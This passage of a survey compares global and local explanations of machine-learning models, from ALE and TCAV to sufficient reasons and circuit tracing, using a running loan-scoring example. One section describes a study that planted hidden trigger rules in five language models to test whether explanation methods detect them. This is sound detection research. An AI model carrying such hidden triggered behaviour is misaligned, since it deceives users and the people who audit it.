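The sum covers the intervals up to x. Interval k runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ, and the constant makes the curve average zero. A 60-year-old's age now moves only from, say, 58 to 62, so the person remains believable. Years of work stay the same within each comparison, so their effect cancels out. The method also needs fewer runs of the model than a partial dependence plot, which needs 25 times as many with 50 intervals.

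Partial dependence and ALE can give very different plots for the loan network. If the bank's customers change so that all loans in the upper half of the size range are secured and all others are unsecured, the partial dependence plot for size stays flat at 50. It still averages in small secured loans and large unsecured ones, which no longer occur. With ALE computed over four intervals of 0.5 each, the score falls by 5 points in each of the first two, where every loan is unsecured, and rises by 5 in each of the last two, where every loan is secured. The ALE plot is a V, which matches these customers' scores of 60 at both ends and 50 in the middle.

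The V can also mislead. An unsecured borrower with x = −0.2, who scores 52, might take it as a reason to ask for x = 0.5, but without security that loan scores 45. Apley examined a similar case in which the output is the product of two correlated features. Partial dependence gives a flat line, while ALE gives a U-shaped curve. Apley thought it unclear which was more meaningful and warned against interpreting either one alone when interactions are strong.

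With the bank's original customers, half of the borrowers in each interval have security and half do not, so the ALE curve for size is flat as well. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by plotting the spread of the individual changes around the average. For the loan network, the average slope would be 0 with a standard deviation of 10, whereas a feature that the network ignored would have 0 for both. Plotting the spread takes little extra computation and would have exposed the problem with the flat plots at once.

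ALE's accuracy advantage over partial dependence depends on the model. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) simulated data with two features correlated at 0.9 and compared each method's curves with the ones it would give for the true function. For a model made of many decision trees, trained on 1,250 cases, the average squared error for one of these features was 0.281 with partial dependence and 0.016 with ALE. Training on 10,000 cases reduced the partial dependence error only to about 0.18. But a smoother model, whose form suited the data, had a partial dependence error of 0.005 with 1,250 cases, probably because it extrapolated well to combinations of feature values that never occurred.

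ALE needs more data than partial dependence because each interval uses only the cases that fall in it. When Heiß and colleagues held back 250 of the 1,250 cases and estimated the curves from those alone, the tree model's ALE error roughly tripled to 0.047, while its partial dependence error rose only slightly. They found that estimating the curves from the training data was generally safe, even for models that had overfitted.

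### Concepts instead of pixels

All of these methods assume that a feature means the same thing in every input. This is true of loan size but not of a pixel. The centre pixel may show a beak in one photograph and the sky in the next, so the model's average response to its brightness explains very little. A global explanation of an image classifier needs units that keep their meaning from picture to picture, such as stripes or beaks.

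TCAV, which Kim and others introduced in 2018, is the best-known method of this kind. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect some pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and find the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two groups. For each zebra picture, they then check whether a small push in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra":

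TCAV score = zebra pictures whose score rises ÷ zebra pictures tested

The score is another average, so opposing effects can cancel here too. Meaningless directions raise the model's zebra output for about half the pictures on average, which gives a score of about 50%. A concept that raised the output for half the zebra pictures and lowered it for the other half would also score 50%, so it would appear not to matter.

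Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, build global explanations from named parts of objects. They start with local explanations, searching each picture for small sets of patches that keep the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original level when everything else is blurred. They then name the patches by matching them to similar pictures that people have labelled, which turns a set of patches into a rule such as "head, wing and beak". Finally, a program repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most pictures not yet covered. This produces a short list of combinations that are enough for the classifier to recognise, for example, a bee-eater.

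The matching named patches correctly 84.28% of the time on average across 158 types of object. Rathore and Tadepalli tested the rules on pictures not used in the search, which shows whether a rule applies beyond the pictures that produced it. They also point out that the same rule may hold for several classes. A rule about heads and beaks can correctly describe how the network recognises bee-eaters but fail to distinguish them from other birds.

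In a second version, with rules about how parts are arranged, they removed every rule that mentioned the background because they thought such rules gave no meaningful insight. This reduced the share of pictures the rules covered. Removing these rules is risky for anyone checking a model before use, because they can show that the model relies on the wrong features. For example, if a classifier told huskies from wolves by snow in the background, the rule that showed this would have been removed.

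### Stand-in trees and rules

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) describes a prevailing view that explaining a black box globally means providing a second model that people can read and that captures the black box's overall logic. The linear stand-in for the loan network failed to do this, but a decision tree can do much better. A tree that separates secured from unsecured loans, and then large from small, sorts them into four groups with average scores of 55, 45, 45 and 55. It explains 75% of the variation in the network's scores and matches practically all of its approvals and refusals.

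However, the usual algorithm for growing a tree may not find it. The algorithm makes one split at a time, choosing the one that most improves the fit. Splitting on only one feature leaves the average score at 50, so no first split improves the fit, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing the one that would allow a second split to improve it.

Language models pose a similar difficulty, because single words are as poor a basis for global rules as single pixels. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, therefore had each model rate thousands of topics on 11 qualities, such as how common, positive or controversial they were. The model then wrote an explanation of each topic, and programs measured properties of the text such as its length and readability. This turned each model's behaviour into a table of numbers that ordinary methods could analyse.

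Sovrano planted rules in five models so that the right answers would be known. For example, a hidden instruction told the model to write several paragraphs whenever a topic was uncommon and at least moderately positive. Fourteen combinations of a trigger and an affected property, across the five models, gave 70 cases. Averaged Shapley values ranked a relevant quality first in 42% of cases for the GPT models and 33% for the Llama models, but they cannot express a rule. Single decision trees never recovered a planted rule exactly. RuleFit, an older method that takes rules from many trees and keeps the most predictive, ranked the exact rule first in 22 of the 70 cases.

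Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, reached 40. It uses averaged Shapley values to decide which qualities the trees should try and which rules to keep. The loan network suggests why this helps. Size and security each have an average Shapley value of 2.5, even though neither is worth splitting on first.

RuleSHAP's advantage is smaller than it looks from these counts. Sovrano also measured how well each method's top rule picked out the topics that had triggered the planted behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect. RuleSHAP's median was 0.76 and RuleFit's was 0.75, so RuleFit often found a rule that was worded differently but worked almost as well. The test also favoured both methods, because Sovrano wrote the planted rules in terms of the same 11 qualities that the methods searched, while a model's own behaviour may depend on something that nobody rated.

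The complete stand-in is also too long for anyone to hold in mind, since RuleSHAP produced between 943 and 2,316 rules for each model. In GPT-4o, the planted rule about uncommon, positive topics ranked first, with about 18 times the weight of the next rule, so a reader could have stopped there. Planted rules are likely to stand out in this way, but a model's ordinary behaviour may be spread over hundreds of rules of similar weight.

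## Whether local and global explanations can replace each other

Global explanations tend to be averages that can hide opposite effects, or lists of rules too long to read. Local explanations are often easier to produce, so one might hope to explain the whole model by collecting enough of them. This hope is partly justified, and so is the reverse assumption that anyone who understands a model in general knows the reason for each of its decisions.

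In the loan network, local and global explanations each leave something out. For a loan of size x, the local rule 50 − 10x explains the score of any unsecured loan, and 50 + 10x explains the score of any secured one. Together these rules describe the whole network, if the bank also says which rule applies to which loan. Averaging them gives a constant 50, the same uninformative answer as the flat partial dependence line. The global formula, 50 + 10xg, gives the refused applicant's score of 42 only after someone fills in the facts of that case, x = 0.8 and g = −1.

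### Reducing 500 explanations to five

A local explanation for every possible input would cover a model completely, but nobody could read them all, so the useful question is how few are enough. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, started from the observation that similar cases often have nearly interchangeable explanations. They generate a large set of simple local models, such as the linear ones that LIME fits, and try each of them on every case in the data. A local model covers a case if its output is within a chosen tolerance of the original model's output. For a set of local models,

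coverage = cases that at least one of them covers ÷ all cases

A program picks the local model that covers the most cases, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new cases, until it reaches a chosen number of models. The selected models always cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of that size, and in practice they came close to the best. Seppäläinen and colleagues prefer a version that is also designed to keep the average error small.

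They tested the method on 12 datasets, from used-car prices to simulated particle collisions. On most of them, about five local models predicted the original model's output on new cases as well as the full set. For the particle data, the program chose four local models out of 500, and these agreed with physical theory. For example, they treated wider jets of particles as more likely to come from gluons than from quarks.

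This result is good evidence that most local explanations of such models are redundant, but weaker evidence that five of them capture the model, because five can easily match 500 if the 500 are poor. On census data on incomes, a single linear model had a smaller error on new cases than the full sets of local linear models, although it came within the tolerance for only about 60% of the cases. The datasets were also all tables with at most a few dozen columns, and only four of the 12 original models were neural networks.

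New cases are difficult because someone has to decide which local model applies to them. For a case already in the data, the program chooses the local model whose output is closest to the original model's. For a new case, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the most similar case in the data and use its local model. Suppose the bank records loan sizes in dollars and the refused applicant wanted $18,000. If the data contain a secured loan of $18,001 and the nearest unsecured loan is $18,050, the secured one counts as more similar, because the difference in security is tiny compared with a difference of $50. The applicant would get the rule for secured loans, which implies a score of 58. Seppäläinen and colleagues accept that the approach has obvious limits and advise users to choose a measure of similarity that suits their data.

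High coverage can also be misleading, because each case is matched with the local model that fits it best, chosen after looking at the answer. With a tolerance of 2 points, the five statements "the score is 42", "46", "50", "54" and "58" cover every loan the bank offers. None of them uses the loan's size or security, so all the information is in the choice of statement. The local models in the study are much more informative, but the method still doesn't produce a readable rule for when each one applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it ignores how the cases assigned to each model are distributed. For the loan network, the missing rule would only have to label each formula "secured" or "unsecured", but without those labels the two formulas are not a global explanation.

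### What averaging removes

The simplest way to get a global explanation from local ones is to average them. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether this average can replace the explanation of a single case. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at one layer of GPT-2 into 32,768 features. They then trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Each sentence's SHAP values were its local explanation, and the average of these values over 2,000 sentences, with signs kept, was the global explanation.

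To find out which features mattered, they switched off one feature at a time in 100 sentences and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the average correlation between the scores and these effects. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the features in the same order, and a negative correlation means that the scores tended to reverse the order.

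| What the scores should predict | Features compared | Linear, local | Linear, averaged | Network, local | Network, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | All candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Size of the effect | Active ones only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of the effect | All candidates | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction of the effect | Active ones only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

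The local scores seem much better at ranking features by importance mostly because they reflect which features are active. Most features are inactive in any one sentence, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing, but some of these features still have high averaged scores. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the local scores were no longer better, and for the neural network the averaged scores were clearly better. Someone who has a general ranking and knows which features are active in a sentence can therefore judge those features' importance at least as well as someone with SHAP values for that sentence.

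The local scores kept their advantage for direction, meaning whether a feature pushes a particular sentence towards "wonderful" or "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys this information.

The kind of average they used makes this loss almost unavoidable, at least for the linear classifier. A SHAP value measures a difference from the average case, so the positive and negative values tend to cancel. Suppose a bank's model takes 5 points off a borrower's score for each unit of loan size. The SHAP value for size is −4 for a loan 0.8 units above average and +4 for a loan 0.8 units below, and it averages zero over all borrowers, even though a larger loan always lowers the score. The average becomes slightly negative if the loans in the analyst's sample are slightly larger than those in the reference group, and slightly positive if they are slightly smaller. In the study,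 the reference group was only 100 sentences, so chance probably determined many of the signs.

When Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened features instead of switching them off, the linear classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for the averaged SHAP values. The weights are the same for every sentence, so they are a global explanation, as the averages are. Global explanations can therefore provide directional information too.

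The local scores also predicted direction poorly, with correlations of 0.14 or less. This may be partly because the SHAP values explain the classifiers while the experiment measures GPT-2, so even a perfect explanation of a classifier could predict the results poorly. The study covers only one small language model, one layer and one task.

### Reasons for one decision and for all of them

Bassan and colleagues proved how local and global sufficient reasons are related. Holding the features in a global sufficient reason fixed determines the decision for every input, while a local one only has to determine it for one input.

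Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either security or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, either one alone is a sufficient reason for approval. For an applicant with neither, both features are needed to explain the refusal, so the smallest global sufficient reason contains both.

A global sufficient reason is also a sufficient reason for each individual decision, but it may include features that the decision did not need. Suppose another lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions. For an applicant who meets all 20, any 10 are enough, which gives 184,756 equally short reasons. The only global sufficient reason is the full list of 20, which is correct, but the applicant learns very little from it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also criticizes global sufficient reasons for often including nearly all of a model's features.

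Local reasons can also be combined into a global one. Bassan and colleagues do this with contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that could reverse a decision if changed. A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason for every input. Otherwise, changing the features in a contrastive reason it missed could reverse a decision without changing anything in the supposedly sufficient reason. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason across all inputs.

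In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature appears in all three, so one feature is not enough. The set {2, 4} works, because feature 2 is in {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, and feature 4 is in {4, 5, 6}.

The sets {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} would work too, but only because the list in the example is incomplete. Their theorem says that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. If changing features 1 and 2 together reverses a decision, then changing them one at a time must reverse it at one of the two steps. The feature changed at that step is a contrastive reason by itself for some input, so a full list for a real model would include it. If the full list also contained {2} and {4}, then {2, 4} would be the only smallest set.

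For this kind of explanation, the local reasons together make up the global one, but only if they include every reason that matters. The result also depends on counting every combination of features as a possible input. If the bank holds a property deed for exactly the secured loans, then among real borrowers size and the deed determine every decision just as size and security do, so the global reason is no longer unique.

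*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) uses the term "global sufficient reason" differently, to mean a condition that guarantees a particular outcome for every input that meets it. In the loan network, "secured and at least medium-sized" guarantees approval, and so does "unsecured and at most medium-sized". Such a condition is closer to what a regulator would want to read, and a model can have many of them.

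### Which kind is harder to compute

Bassan and colleagues' results on how hard it is for a computer to find the smallest sufficient reason depend on the type of model.

| Model | For one decision | For all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Efficient |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

An efficient solution is one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the model. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems probably have no efficient solution, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably even harder.

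A linear model's individual decisions are easier to explain than all its decisions together. Suppose a lender gives 8, 6, 4 and 1 points for four qualifications and approves anyone with at least 12. To explain why an applicant with the first two was approved, a program can fix the qualifications worth the most points, one at a time, until changing the rest couldn't reverse the approval. The 8 and the 6 are enough. To explain all decisions, the program has to find out whether the 1-point qualification ever matters. It matters only if some combination of the others adds up to exactly 11, and none does. If the pass mark were 11, it would matter, because 6 + 4 = 10. With 50 qualifications, there could be an enormous number of combinations to check, and no shortcut works in every case.

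For decision trees, the order is reversed because the global reason is unique. A program can start with all the features and drop any it doesn't need, and it will end up with the same set whatever sequence it tries them in. Each check only requires comparing pairs of endpoints in the tree. For a single decision, different sequences may lead to different minimal reasons, some much longer than others.

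This uniqueness also helps with neural networks, although each check is hard. With a tool that can prove facts about a network, the global task takes about one check per feature, while the local task may take exponentially many.

Other questions about a neural network are harder to answer globally than locally. A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it alone would reverse the decision, and checking this takes one extra run of the network. Checking whether the feature is necessary for every decision is coNP-complete.

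Bassan and colleagues call a model more "globally interpretable" when the global version of an explanation is easier to compute than the local version. By this definition, neural networks are more globally interpretable for some kinds of explanation, but this doesn't mean that people understand a network better as a whole than one decision at a time. The theorems concern the worst-case difficulty of computing an explanation, and an explanation that takes a year to compute may be easy to read. An explanation may also give little information. For example, the loan network's global sufficient reason, {size, security}, would be the same if the bank reversed its policy and approved only the loans it now refuses.

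The theorems matter to someone who needs a guarantee. An auditor can prove directly that a decision tree never uses gender, without collecting an explanation of every decision. Having a quick method for explaining single decisions doesn't mean there is one for the whole model.

### One prompt and the whole network

Researchers who study the internal steps of language models face the same choice. The Dallas experiment explained one prompt with a graph of which features influenced which. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind it. On a particular prompt, one feature's simplest direct effect on another is

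effect = activation of the first feature × virtual weight between the two

The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the virtual weight stays the same because it comes from the replacement model's weights. In principle, reading the virtual weights could show how the features interact on every prompt.

Many of these virtual weights are misleading. Millions of features share the same limited space inside the network, so nearly all of them have some connection to each other. Two features may have a large virtual weight between them but never be active on the same text, so the connection never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

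Their main remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by how active the first feature typically is when the second is active:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average(a₁a₂) ÷ average(a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two features. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if the first feature's activation averages 4, with more weight given to texts where the second feature is more active. With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the adjusted weights depend heavily on which features are active together, so some tiny virtual weights become important. The adjustment also misses inhibition, because a feature that always silences another is never active together with it.

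Restricting the inputs made the connections between features easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the connections between these features were interpretable. For instance, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, fed into a feature for answers that end in 5. This explanation covers many prompts but only a small part of what the model does. Outside such narrow areas, they found most of the global connections difficult to understand, partly because virtual weights leave out the effects that pass through attention.

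Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a single-layer model. The strongest direct connection from the text fragment "IN" promoted "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Writing out all the connections turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output hardly worsened the model's predictions, but still left about 100 million to read. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a whole network, and suspect a better way of dividing the network into parts would help more.

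The alternative is to build up from single prompts. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to automate the slow step of grouping a graph's features. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia passages and had a language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention.

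This means local explanations take much less work to produce, but merging them is still difficult because a model can use different features on different prompts for what seems to be the same purpose. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) deals with a simpler case, combining graphs for several phrasings of one fact and discarding any feature that moves in different directions on different phrasings. This is a sensible way to remove noise when the fact stays the same, but it could remove a real effect across different kinds of input. A similar filter would discard loan size from an explanation of the bank's network, because size raises some scores and lowers others.

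### Giving people both kinds

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested whether people benefit from having both local and global explanations. They extended TCAV, which tests whether an image classifier uses a concept such as stripes, so that it also scores concepts for a single picture. Averaging these scores gives a global explanation in the same units, so users can compare one picture with the rest of its class. In one set of hand-picked pictures, stripes mattered more and "horse" mattered less when the zebra was closer to the camera.

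They then asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Everyone got some basic facts about the classifier. One group got no explanation, another got the global scores for six concepts, and a third got those scores and the scores for each picture.

| Explanation | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
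| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

The global explanation alone did not help and may have done slight harm. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was about single pictures, many deliberately unusual, so it was a poor test of the usefulness of global explanations. A participant who knows that stripes matter in general still has to guess whether the classifier detected stripes in an unusual picture.

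The improvement in the third group is large, but it may overstate how much those participants understood. A local score measures how much a concept contributed to the classifier's output for the same picture participants are asked about, so the scores can reveal the answer. For a picture of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the classifier did not label as a zebra, every concept scored zero. A stricter test would show people explanations of some pictures and ask them about others.

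The third group also did better than people with no explanation mainly on pictures that the classifier got right, where the two groups' accuracies were 84% and 66%. Someone checking a model most needs an explanation when the model is wrong, but on the 11 pictures that the classifier got wrong, the accuracies were 74% and 68%, a difference that could easily be chance.

No group received only the local scores, so the experiment can't show whether the global ones added anything. Some participants reported using both together. They gave a picture's score for "animal" more weight than its score for "colour" because they had learned from the global explanation that "animal" mattered more to the classifier overall.
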